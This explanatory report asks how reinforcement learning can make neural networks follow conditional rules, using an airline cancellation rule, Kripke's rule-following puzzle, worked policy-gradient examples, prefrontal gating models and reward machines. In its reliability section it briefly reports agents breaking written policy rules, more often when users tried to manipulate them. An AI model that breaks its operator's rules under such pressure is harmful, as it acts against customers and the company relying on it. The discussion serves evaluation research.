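# Can reward training make neural networks follow conditional rules, and how reliably?

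## What a policy, a reward and a rule are

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring the results of its actions with numbers, then adjusting the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. It first became famous for its use in board games and video games. Since the early 2020s, AI companies have also applied it to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, and to agents, which are language models that can look up and change records through software tools.

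Much of the work people would like to give agents has conditions attached. For example, a pharmacist dispenses certain drugs only with a prescription, and a bank releases some payments only after two people sign. Training can reward a system for acting when such a condition holds and for not acting when it doesn't. Whether the system's behaviour then follows the condition, including in situations not seen in training, depends on the details of the training and on what is meant by following a rule.

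### An airline agent

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulated customer-service desks for testing agents. At the airline desk, one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent, which has six tools for reading the airline's database and six for changing it. The agent also receives a written policy, which is the company's rulebook in ordinary English. Under the policy's cancellation rule, if the passenger has already flown any portion of the flight, the agent cannot help and must transfer the customer to a human. The original rule has further requirements, which are left out here (for example, that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, holds a business ticket or has insurance that covers the reason, or that the airline itself cancelled the flight). The simplified rule is to cancel a booking only if the passenger has flown no part of it. Whether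 the passenger has flown any part is the condition, meaning the feature of the situation on which the right action depends.

In this report, "policy" without the word "written" means the mapping from what an agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. Given a particular conversation and booking record, the agent might cancel with probability 0.97, transfer the customer with probability 0.02 and ask another question with probability 0.01. The policy is the full set of these probabilities, for every conversation and record the agent could meet. A neural network computes them through a long chain of simple arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing the weights changes the policy.

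The reward is the number that a training process assigns to an action or to a whole attempt. The benchmark's score, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the final database state and the conversation log, could serve as the reward. The return is the total reward over an attempt. When rewards arrive at several steps, researchers often discount later ones by a factor γ per step, with γ just below 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … For an airline agent that gets one undiscounted score at the end, reward and return are the same number. The goal of training is to raise the average return over the training distribution, which is the range of situations used in training, weighted by how often each occurs.

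The score carries little information. An attempt earns 0 whether it cancels a part-flown booking or the wrong customer's booking, so the score doesn't distinguish the two mistakes. If the network's behaviour comes to depend on the condition, that is because of a pattern of scores across many attempts.

### Habit, condition, stated rule

If the agent refuses to cancel a part-flown booking, that single refusal is consistent with three explanations. The agent may have a fixed habit of never cancelling anything. Its behaviour may vary with the condition, so that it would have cancelled if the passenger had flown nothing. Or it may be executing a stated rule, which means that some process stores the rule explicitly, checks whether the condition is true and acts on the result.

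Psychologists have long distinguished behaviour shaped by experience from behaviour controlled by instructions. Skinner introduced the term "rule-governed behavior" for the second kind in 1966, according to *The Polish adaptation of the measurements of rule-governed behaviors*. *Development and initial validation of the Generalized Tracking Questionnaire* illustrates the first kind with a rat that learns to press a lever only once a minute has passed since its last food. The rat's pressing depends on a condition, but nobody supposes that the rat puts that condition into words.

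Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies a similar scale to neural networks. A classical expert system has explicit knowledge of a rule, because it retrieves the rule from a store and applies it. A network may merely conform to a rule, meaning that its outputs match what the rule prescribes. Tacit knowledge lies in between. It is an internal structure that functions as the rule and causes the behaviour, but finding it in the weights takes considerable interpretation. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, on evidence that the paper calls preliminary. Reward can clearly produce at least conformity. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that developed a regular signalling code under task reward, which fits a rule nobody had stated to them.

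Rule-like behaviour is behaviour that changes with the condition as a stated rule would require, whatever produces it inside the network. Language-model agents make this neutral term necessary because their input includes the text of the airline's policy, which makes them look as if they execute stated rules. The weights still determine how that text affects the output, and the same weights process both the clause about flown flights and a customer's pleading.

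### One record, many rules

Could a long record of correct actions settle which rule an agent has learned? Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains the best-known argument that it could not. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke's sceptic, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the case, proposes that this person has been following a different rule all along, "quus":

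    x quus y = x + y    if x and y are both below 57
    x quus y = 5        otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both addition and quus. The two rules give different answers for 68 + 57, where addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Infinitely many other rules also fit the person's past sums, because the bound can be set higher and the 5 can be replaced by any other number.

The airline agent's rule also has rivals. Suppose that in training, the first departure was in the past for every partly flown booking and in the future for every unflown one, and no booking had more than six flights. Training then contained only the cases in the first two columns below.

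| Candidate rule | Nothing flown, departs next week | Outbound flown last week | Passenger missed the outbound last week, nothing flown | Eight flights, the first already flown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel only if no flight flown | cancel | refuse | cancel | refuse |
| Cancel only if the first departure is still to come | cancel | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Cancel if no flight flown, or if there are more than six flights | cancel | refuse | cancel | cancel |

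An agent following any of these rules would have earned full reward. I think the rule about dates is the more worrying alternative in practice, though the rule with the odd exception for long bookings is closer to Kripke's.

 Dates and flown flights go together in almost any real set of bookings, so training data will seldom separate them by accident.

Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about a speaker makes it true that they meant addition, which is a stronger conclusion than an engineer needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through the replies. One is that the speaker learned a general instruction and not just a list of sums, but the sceptic can also give a deviant reading of the words or symbols in that instruction. Another is that the speaker is disposed to give the sum, but the sceptic can then move the bound beyond any number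 the speaker could handle. The sceptic also rejects an appeal to the simplicity of addition.

A trained network is an easier case in one respect. Its weights fix what it will output for 68 + 57, and anyone can run it and look. The airline decides which answer is correct. The remaining puzzle is whether we can infer from the cases someone has run what the network will do in the cases nobody has. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that the training distribution plays the same role as the speaker's past sums, and that success on fresh test cases only makes the finite record longer. They also found that models near-perfect at addition collapsed on numbers longer than those in training. None of this shows that networks generally learn quus-like rules. Simplicity may be a decent reason to expect the plainer rule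 even if it is a poor answer to the sceptic, but that expectation has to be tested.

### Changing only the condition

The natural test of whether an agent follows a conditional rule is to change only the condition and check that the agent acts correctly both when the condition holds and when it doesn't. For example, two test cases can have the same customer, request and booking, and differ only in what the passenger has already flown. The agent should cancel the booking if the passenger has flown nothing, and transfer the customer if the passenger has flown the outbound flight. It passes only if it gets both cases right.

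Scoring by pairs prevents an agent from earning credit for a fixed habit. An agent that never cancels passes half the single cases because it avoids every forbidden cancellation, and an agent that always cancels passes the other half. Both score zero on pairs. An agent that flips a coin in each case to choose between the two correct actions passes, on average, half the cases but only a quarter of the pairs.

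Published benchmarks have had this flaw. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. It passed 38 percent of them, because some tasks involve requests that the rules forbid, and the scoring counted inaction as a correct refusal. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed 35 percent.

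A pair is a weaker test if its two copies differ in more than the condition being tested. If the part-flown copy also has an earlier departure date, for example, an agent that looks only at dates will pass. To catch that agent, both copies need a first departure in the past, with a passenger who boarded in one and missed the flight in the other. Budding makes the same point about a network that sorts cats from dogs and might be using either their ears or their pupils. Testing it on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish between the two hypotheses. Each well-matched pair rules out some alternative explanations of the behavior, but no finite set of pairs can rule out all of them.

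### The rule as a program

Explicit symbolic control is control by a readable program, automaton, planner or check that applies the rule directly. For the airline it takes three lines:

    if any(flight.flown for flight in booking.flights):
        return "transfer to a human"
    return "cancel"

The quus problem looks different for this program because anyone who can read the code can see that it returns "cancel" only when no flight in the booking is marked "flown", however many flights the booking has. The customer's wording makes no difference, since the program never receives it. τ²-Bench has no such program between the agent and the database. The written policy includes a warning that the cancellation tool does not check the rules, so compliance depends on the model.

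People still have to supply the program with a correct rule. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the airline's written policy and counted 15 places that allow more than one defensible reading. Cao also points out that the clause about flown flights doesn't specify whether "the flight" means the whole reservation or only the segment the customer wants to change. In a case where the customer had already flown two segments, the model Mistral Large 3 acted on both readings, once refusing to change the remaining flights and once offering to cancel only the return portion. The word `any` in the program implements the whole-reservation reading. A programmer who chose the other reading would check a single segment, and that program would run equally well. The older τ-bench wording, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, was clearer.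 It allowed the agent to cancel only a whole trip, and only if the customer hadn't used any segment.

The code also needs correct facts. `flight.flown` is reliable only if it is set correctly, and Cao describes reservations whose flight dates have passed although no status field marks the flights as flown. A programmer might treat every flight with a past date as flown, which would reintroduce the faulty date rule in code. Someone must also decide whether a plane now in the air counts as flown.

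### Four senses of "reliable"

Claims that an agent reliably follows a rule vary widely in strength. Let V(x) be the probability that the agent breaks the rule in situation x.

The weakest claim concerns the average violation rate, the mean of V(x) over ordinary situations. This rate can be low even for an agent that ignores the rule's condition. If 5 percent of cancellation requests involve part-flown bookings, an agent that always cancels breaks the rule in only 5 percent of attempts. The rate also depends on whether violations are counted per action or per attempt. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 percent of its actions, independently each time, will break it at least once in about 18 percent of attempts that take twenty actions.

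Out-of-distribution performance is the same average over situations that differ in kind from those in training, such as longer bookings or an unfamiliar status code. Performance against an adversary is the worst case, the highest V(x) that someone can cause by choosing the inputs they control. An agent gets the worst possible score on this measure if a single phrase always makes it break the rule, even if ordinary customers would never type that phrase. A proof covering all inputs shows that V(x) is zero for every x in a stated set.

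Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, counted the share of attempts in which an agent broke at least one rule that ordinary code could have checked. On the airline tasks, the share fell from 52 percent with GPT-4o to 20 percent with the later GPT-5, though the researchers could not classify another 10 percent of GPT-5's attempts. On a medical-records benchmark, GPT-5 broke such rules in 23 percent of ordinary attempts and in 62 percent of attempts on a separate set of tasks where the user tried to manipulate it. When code blocked forbidden actions, the share was necessarily zero. Hong and colleagues argue that a company that one incident could ruin should care more about which actions it can rule out than about how its agent usually behaves.

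*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and leaves out deliberate attacks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency score on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Two agents that both average 50 percent can therefore score 0 and 1 for consistency, if one succeeds half the time on every task and the other always fails on the same half of the tasks. The second agent is much easier to work around.

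Whichever sense of reliability is meant, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence. It adds that the evidence becomes out of date when the model, the prompt or the tools change. A learned airline agent therefore needs its paired tests run again whenever its model changes. The three-line program contains no model, so a change of model doesn't affect the proof about it, but the proof no longer applies if the airline changes the definition of "flown" in its database.

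## How reward makes a network's action depend on a condition

A trained agent has to learn the airline's condition from the scores its attempts receive, whereas a programmer could write it directly into code. Training changes the network's weights slightly after each batch of attempts, and the agent's behaviour comes to depend on the condition only if these small changes combine to produce that dependence.

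### One policy-gradient update

A policy-gradient method shifts a network's weights to make better-rewarded actions more likely. In REINFORCE, the simplest such method, one update goes as follows.

1. The training program presents a situation x, and the network computes a probability for each action.
2. The program picks an action a at random according to those probabilities, so an action with probability 0.02 comes up about once in fifty attempts.
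3. The attempt earns a reward R. The program subtracts a baseline b, which is an estimate of the reward to expect in that situation. The difference, R − b, is the advantage.
4. For every weight w, the program works out how steeply the logarithm of the chosen action's probability would rise if w rose a little.
5. The program multiplies that slope by the advantage and by a small step size η, and adds the result to w.

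In symbols, with π(a | x) for the policy's probability of action a in situation x:

    change in w = η × (R − b) × ∂ log π(a | x) / ∂w

The logarithm corrects for likely actions coming up more often than unlikely ones. The slope of log π is the slope of π divided by π, and action a comes up with frequency π, so the two factors cancel when we average over many attempts. This leaves the slope of the expected reward, so the average update raises expected reward. The probabilities always sum to 1, so subtracting the same baseline from every action's reward doesn't change the average update, but it does make individual updates less noisy.

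Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained a second network to supply the baseline. Learning sometimes succeeded without it, but much less reliably. After training, the first network could do its task alone. Each attempt at the task was a series of many actions, and each action got credit only for later rewards, because it couldn't affect earlier ones.

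### Comparing attempts at the same task

For a large language model, a second network of similar size is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gets its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of attempts, a scorer rewards each one, and the advantage of attempt i is

    (reward of attempt i − group mean) / group standard deviation

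The scorer in *DeepSeekMath* was a trained model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which a program compares the answer with a known one and gives it a score of 1 or 0.

Suppose the airline agent makes eight attempts at one part-flown booking. Two transfer the customer to a human and score 1, and six cancel and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the reward arrives only at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The greeting in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the step that looked up the flight record. The greeting's credit averages out over many groups, because failed attempts contain greetings too. GRPO also limits how much changing a token's probability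 can improve the training objective in one update, and it penalises drift from a reference model.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, notes that groups with little variation can come from the hardest tasks, where only a few attempts succeed. In a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a single success has an advantage of about 7.9.

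When every attempt in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. If an agent transfers the customer with probability 0.02, the chance of at least one transfer is only 15 percent in a group of eight attempts, but 73 percent in a group of 64.

All the attempts in a group concern the same booking, so GRPO never compares a part-flown booking with an unflown one. Groups for unflown bookings make cancelling more likely, and groups for part-flown bookings make transferring more likely. Both kinds of group change the same weights, and how those changes combine determines whether the network learns a conditional policy or a habit.

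### Two contexts and two weights

The smallest useful example has two contexts, A and B, and two actions, Left and Right. The network's input x is +1 in A and −1 in B. Left earns a reward of 1 in A, Right earns 1 in B, and the other choices earn 0. The policy has two weights:

    P(Left) = sigmoid(w0 + w1·x),   where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weight w0 has the same effect in both contexts, so it can only encode a habit, a preference for one action regardless of context. The condition weight, w1, has opposite effects in the two contexts. Both weights start at 0, so P(Left) starts at 0.5 in both contexts.

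Take a step size of 1 and no baseline. In context A, the network picks Left half the time, and the reward then adds 0.5 to both weights. When it picks Right it earns nothing and the weights stay put. The average change in A is therefore +0.25 for each weight. In context B, a rewarded Right lowers w0 by 0.5 and raises w1 by 0.5, for averages of −0.25 and +0.25. Weighting by how often each context occurs gives

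    average change in w0 = 0.25 × (share of A − share of B)
    average change in w1 = 0.25 × (share of A + share of B) = 0.25

If the contexts are equally frequent, the gradient is 0 for the habit weight and 0.25 for the condition weight. The two contexts cancel each other's effect on the habit and reinforce each other's effect on the condition, so a conditional policy forms. After one step, the network picks the right action with probability 0.562 in both contexts. (A baseline of 0.5 would leave these averages alone and remove the noise entirely at this first step: every attempt in A would then add exactly 0.25 to both weights, whichever action the network picked.)

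If A makes up 95 percent of cases, the gradients become 0.225 for the habit weight and 0.25 for the condition weight. After one step, P(Left in A) is about 0.617 but P(Right in B) is only about 0.506, so the network has learned mostly to go Left.

With more training steps, the network learns the rare context, B, but slowly. The sum w0 + w1 controls behaviour in A, and the difference w1 − w0 controls behaviour in B. At the start, the sum grows 19 times as fast as the difference because A is 19 times as common as B. The table shows training that follows the exact average gradient.

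| Steps of size 1 | Equal shares: right action in either context | 95 percent A: Left in A | 95 percent A: Right in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.617 | 0.506 |
| 13 | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.580 |
| 133 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.900 |

After 13 steps, the network with lopsided training picks the right action in 93 percent of training cases, compared with 90 percent for the network with balanced training. On matched pairs, which require the right action in both contexts, it succeeds 55 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the balanced network. A developer who looked only at average reward would therefore prefer the network that follows the condition less reliably.

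The habit of going Left also persists after the network has mostly learned context B. By step 133, w0 is about 1.65 and w1 is about 3.85. When this network receives a weaker version of B's signal, x = −0.3, it goes Left with probability 0.62. With balanced training, w0 stays at 0, so any negative x makes Right more likely than Left.

*Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on language-model agents for long-running work, reports that learning to act on context depended critically on a balanced set of training tasks. If one action is best too often, the model can raise its average reward by favouring that action regardless of context. The paper includes a proof that, in a two-action problem close to this one, REINFORCE converges to a context-aware policy when the tasks are sufficiently balanced, while imbalance produces a preference for one action that generalises poorly outside the training distribution.

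The way the input represents the condition also matters. Suppose x is 1 in A and 0 in B. Updates in A then raise both w0 and w1, but only w0 affects the output in B. With A at 95 percent, one step lowers P(Right in B) from 0.5 to 0.444, and ten steps lower it to about 0.22 while raising P(Left in A) to 0.93. Training has temporarily made the network worse in the rare context. *Ray Interference* (2019) analyses this effect in a similar problem and shows that one bias term shared between contexts is enough to cause it. It measures interference by the cosine of the angle between the two contexts' gradients, which is negative when progress in one context undoes progress in the other. The cosine is −0.71 for the 0/1 version of the example. P(Right in B) rose slowly and never fell in the ±1 version because the cosine there is exactly 0.

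### When reward can teach a condition

A network can learn to act on a condition only if its input reflects that condition. If x were 0 in both contexts, w1 would have no effect on the output and would never change. With 95 percent of cases from A, the best available policy would be to always go Left. Similarly, an airline agent can't learn to act on whether a passenger boarded if its tools don't show it.

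The reward has to depend on the condition too. If Left earned the reward in both contexts, and the contexts were equally frequent, the average changes would be 0.25 for w0 and 0 for w1, so the network would learn to favor Left regardless of context. Similarly, reward doesn't teach an airline agent to act on whether anyone has flown if the scoring program never checks this, even if the written policy is strict about it. Reward also doesn't distinguish the intended condition from other cues that coincide with it in training.

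Finally, the rarer case has to come up often enough, and the network has to try both actions in it. Networks seldom start with an even 0.5 chance of each action, and a language model already has many habits by this stage of training. If the ±1 example starts at w0 = 3, the network goes Left 95 percent of the time in either context. With B still at 5 percent of cases, the network goes Right in B about once in 420 attempts, and no other action in B earns a reward. Adding part-flown bookings to the training set makes that case less rare, and making more attempts at each booking gives the network more chances to try the unlikely action.

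Reward training can only reinforce actions the model tries, and a result in *DeepSeekMath* suggests how much this limit matters for language models. Reward training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several sampled answers, but not the chance that at least one of the samples was correct. *DeepSeekMath* tentatively concludes that training made the model favour correct answers it could already produce, without adding to its fundamental abilities. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, but it is what one would expect given this limit.

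Some conditions also need more than a weight per input. Suppose there are two signals, each +1 or −1, and Left is correct when they match and Right is correct when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, neither signal alone helps predict which action is correct, and the average change is 0 for w0 and for the weight on each signal. A weight on the product of the signals would have an average change of 0.25. Networks with hidden layers can compute such products internally, but training has to develop that computation as well as connect it to the action.

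### Conditions that have to be remembered

In the two-context example, the network sees x when it acts, but an airline agent may read in the customer's first message that the passenger took the outbound flight and decide about the cancellation twenty messages later. For problems like this, where the current observation leaves out relevant information, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy over the whole history of observations, π(a | o₀, …, oₜ). A language model can take the conversation so far as part of its input. A recurrent network carries information forward because each unit receives the network's activity from the previous step along with the new input.

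Learning is harder when the network has to remember the cue. If the cue x appears at the start, followed by a blank delay and then a signal to act that is identical in both contexts, some weights have to preserve a trace of the cue and others have to turn that trace into the right action. Neither set of weights increases reward without the other.

Song and colleagues showed that reward alone can train a recurrent network to make its action depend on a condition. In one task, taken from an experiment with monkeys, the network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue for which of the two to judge. The evidence lasted 750 milliseconds and was followed by a delay of 300 to 1,500 milliseconds. The network earned +1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for failing to wait or to choose. It learned to judge the cued signal, and many of its units responded to combinations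 of cue, evidence and choice, much as neurons do in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. In another task, the network compared two frequencies presented about three seconds (300 time steps) apart.

Holding something in memory can also be treated as an action in its own right. Lloyd, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to use working memory*, used reinforcement learning to decide when a simple memory should take in a new observation. They compared two such algorithms with rats in a maze whose correct choices depended on what had happened earlier, and both algorithms acquired the rule in a way consistent with the rats' behaviour. (Another approach keeps track of past events with a separate automaton.)

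### A gate that holds or releases a rule

In *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control: Rules Without Symbols*, Rougier, Noelle and colleagues (2005) built a model of the prefrontal cortex to explain how a brain could come to follow rules that no one built into it.

The model sees one or two objects, each described along five dimensions (such as colour, size and shape) with four possible features in each. Its four tasks are to name an object's feature, say whether two objects match, pick out the smaller feature, and pick out the larger one. In every task only one dimension matters at a time, and the rule is which dimension to attend to. For a large blue circle, the correct name is "circle" if the dimension is shape and "blue" if it is colour. Sometimes an input indicates the dimension; otherwise the model has to find it by trial and error and remember it. The dimension stays the same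 for blocks of 200 trials.

A layer of 30 units represents the prefrontal cortex. Its activity feeds into the layers that connect objects to responses and strengthens their processing of one dimension over the others. A gate controls whether this activity persists. *On the neural basis of rule-guided behavior* (Noelle, 2012) compares the arrangement to a fenced enclosure. While the gate is closed, it keeps the current pattern in and distracting inputs out. When it opens, another pattern can replace the current one.

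Errors in predicting reward operate the gate. Kriete and Noelle (2015), in *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, write the signal as

    δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V is the reward the network predicts from then on, and γ is the discount factor. Many neuroscientists think the firing of certain dopamine cells carries a signal like δ. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than predicted and the gate holds the current pattern. If δ is negative, the gate releases it. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 0.9 and the trial ends with this response. A correct response gives δ = +0.1 and the network keeps the rule, while a wrong one gives δ = −0.9 and the network drops it. The model also suppresses the units that were active during the error, so that a different pattern can become active on the next trial.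 It finds the new rule by a more or less random search.

This mechanism lets behaviour change faster than the weights do. Each time the relevant dimension changes, the full model only has to switch patterns of activity, whereas a network without the gate has to relearn its connections.

Reward trains only a small part of the model, the weights leading into the gating unit, which learn from δ. All the other weights learn by a mixture of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, and error correction, which compares the network's response with the correct one. The model therefore received the correct answers during training, unlike an agent trained purely by reward. Its results are evidence about what a reward-driven memory adds to a network that otherwise learns from examples.

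### New stimuli, Stroop and card sorting

Rougier and colleagues tested the model on objects it had not seen in the current task, though it might have seen their features in another task. Training covered 324 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The full model, trained on all four tasks, got about 85 percent of the new cases right and made a third as many errors as networks without the gate or without the prefrontal layer. The same model trained on only two tasks, for the same number of trials, made more than four times as many errors. The researchers tested each network on new cases every 10,000 training trials and used its best result, which somewhat inflates every network's accuracy.

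In the successful networks, each prefrontal unit came to represent a whole dimension, such as colour, with all its features. The gate and the variety of tasks together explain this. During a block of trials about colour, the gate keeps one pattern active while the objects change from red to green to blue, so that pattern becomes connected to every colour. A network with two tasks can use a separate "colour" pattern for each, but this becomes less efficient as tasks are added, so the tasks come to share one pattern. Networks without the gate tended to activate a new pattern for each object and memorise combinations. Networks whose units divided up the dimensions more neatly were more accurate on new cases, with a correlation of 0.97, but the comparison covered only four kinds of network.

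Performance on the training cases was nearly perfect after about ten epochs, but the prefrontal weights kept changing until about epoch 70. Stopping when the training score levelled off would have interrupted the formation of the part of the network that mattered most for new cases.

The researchers then gave the model two standard psychological tests. In the Stroop test, people see colour words in coloured ink, such as "green" in red. A conflicting word slows them when they name the ink, but a conflicting ink hardly slows them when they read the word, because they have had more practice at reading. To imitate this difference, the researchers trained the model on one dimension a quarter as often as on the others. Conflict then slowed its responses on the less practised dimension but not on the more practised one. Training was also lopsided in the two-context example, but here an active rule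 overcomes the habit, although this takes some time. Removing 30 percent of the prefrontal units after training slowed responses on the less practised dimension further, as frontal lobe damage does in patients. The researchers rescaled the model's processing times to fit the human ones, so the pattern of slowing is evidence but the match in absolute times is not.

In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, people sort cards by a dimension they have to discover from being told "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct sorts, the dimension changes without warning. Patients with frontal damage usually find the first rule but keep applying it after the change. In the model, the dimension changed after eight correct responses in a row. As the researchers removed more prefrontal units, the model persisted with the old rule more often, and these errors increased much faster than other kinds.

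Kriete and Noelle later tested the effect of weakening the reward signal, δ. To model findings about autism, they ran each of 100 trained networks twice, once with δ at full strength and once with δ cut to 54 percent. With the weaker signal, errors from persisting with an old rule in the card test rose from an average of 13.8 to 21.4, but interference in the Stroop test didn't change significantly. They had chosen 54 percent because it fitted human data best, so the agreement with people is weak support for the theory of autism. In the model, weakening the signal impaired the network's ability to drop a rule but left its ability to apply one intact.

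Noelle points out that the model learned to apply its own rules to new objects but could not follow a rule it had never practised. People do this whenever they follow an unfamiliar instruction, so the limit is relevant to agents working under written policies. The original gate also held or released everything in memory at once. Later models give different parts of the memory their own gates, and some add gates that control when a stored item may influence behaviour. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a recent model in which reward-prediction errors train both kinds of gate.

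### What the activity of trained networks shows

Noelle draws a distinction much like Budding's between conforming to a rule and having tacit knowledge of it. A rule guides behaviour, rather than merely describing it, only if something in the system represents the rule and that representation helps cause what the system does. In a small recurrent network, researchers can check both requirements by recording every unit's activity and then interfering with some of the units.

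The most detailed account comes from Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They trained each network on all 15 tasks, with an input indicating the current task. In one task, the network had to remember a direction and then respond in that direction, while in another it had to respond in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that the network settles into and stays in while its input is constant.

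In a network trained on just those two tasks, the same direction signal led to different fixed points depending on the task input. Both tasks then used the same ring of fixed points to store the direction of the coming response, so the network applied the "if opposite" part of the rule before it stored the direction. Much larger networks shared structure in the same way, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. In the 15-task networks with units restricted to positive activity, clusters of units carried out particular computations. Disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that used its computation but not others, which is the kind of causal evidence Noelle's definition requires.

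Reusable components may also make new rules easier to learn. The networks in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* could learn new tasks by changing only their input weights and reusing the same recurrent connections.

Driscoll and colleagues trained their networks on the desired outputs rather than reward, but there is some evidence that reward produces comparable structure. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025), a recurrent network learned context-dependent choices from reward. Its units formed groups in which they strongly excited each other and inhibited units in other groups, although nobody had specified this structure in advance.

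Two networks can follow the same rule in very different ways. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) contrast "lazy" and "rich" solutions to problems where the context determines which feature matters. A lazy solution combines the inputs at random in many ways and computes the answer from those combinations. A rich solution builds units that emphasise the relevant features, and it can represent the two contexts' information along orthogonal directions of activity. Networks learn lazy solutions faster, but rich solutions are more robust.

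Animals may move from something like the first to something like the second as they learn. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed neurons in macaques while the animals learned a rule that depended on a combination of two features, like the matching-signals example above. The neurons' activity began as a random mixture and then became selective for the rule. Once the animals had extended the rule to new stimuli, the form of the activity no longer depended on the particular stimuli.

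Reward doesn't determine which kind of solution a network learns. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* used reinforcement learning to train networks repeatedly on one cued-rule task and found that networks with the same performance could differ substantially inside and might be using qualitatively different strategies.

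## Rewards for rules about the order of events

Some rules depend on the order of events. For example, an airline might let its agent cancel a booking only after the customer has confirmed the request. Both the agent and the program that scores it then have to keep track of what has happened so far, because the same action should earn a reward in one attempt and none in another.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) studies such rules in a small simulated office. The agent moves one square at a time and observes only its position. It collects coffee by stepping on a coffee square, delivers the coffee by stepping on the office square, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The rule is to deliver coffee only after collecting it and never to step on a decoration.

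### Why the present state is not enough

A standard reward function assigns a number to a single step, r(s, a, s′), where s is the agent's situation, a is its action and s′ is the resulting situation. A step onto the office square from the square to its left should earn 1 if the agent has collected coffee and 0 if it hasn't. But s, a and s′ are the same in both cases, so every function of this form gives both steps the same number.

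Rewarding each part of the task separately doesn't help. If the coffee square and the office square each earn 1, the agent can skip the coffee and step on and off the office square repeatedly. A reward function can subtract 5 for stepping on a decoration, but training will still favour crossing one whenever that route gains more than 5. For a delivery to earn nothing after a breakage, either the attempt must end at the breakage or the reward must depend on whether one has happened.

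### A reward machine for the coffee rule

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks past events and decides what earns reward next. In its simple form it has four parts:

    U          a finite set of states, including a starting state u0
    F          a finite set of final states, which end the attempt
    δu(u, σ)   the next state, given the current state u and the set σ of events on this step
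    δr(u, σ)   the reward for this step, given the same two things

The events come from a fixed list, which for this rule contains coffee, office and decoration. A separate labelling function, L(s, a, s′), returns the set of events that occurred during each step the agent takes. In the general form of the machine, δr depends only on u and returns a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on details of the step, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

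The coffee rule needs two working states and an end.

| Machine state | Events on this step | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u0: no coffee yet | decoration | end | 0 |
| u0: no coffee yet | coffee, no decoration | u1 | 0 |
| u0: no coffee yet | anything else | u0 | 0 |
| u1: has coffee | decoration | end | 0 |
| u1: has coffee | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| u1: has coffee | anything else | u1 | 0 |

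Suppose the agent crosses the office square, walks on to the coffee and comes back. The events are office, nothing, coffee, nothing, office. The machine stays in u0 for two steps, moves to u1 at the coffee, stays there for a step and ends when the agent returns to the office. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent earns a reward only on its second visit to the office, after it has reached the coffee.

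In a failed attempt, the agent collects the coffee, makes one ordinary move and then steps on a decoration. The machine goes from u0 to u1, stays in u1 and then ends, giving a reward of 0 each time. The agent gets no penalty for breaking the decoration, but it can no longer get the reward of 1.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that must visit A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as it visited A. If that number has no upper bound, no reward machine can express the rule. Bester and colleagues add a counter that goes up by one at each A and down by one at each C, and the agent gets the reward when the counter reaches zero. If attempts have a maximum length, a reward machine with a state for every possible count would also work, but it could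 be very large.

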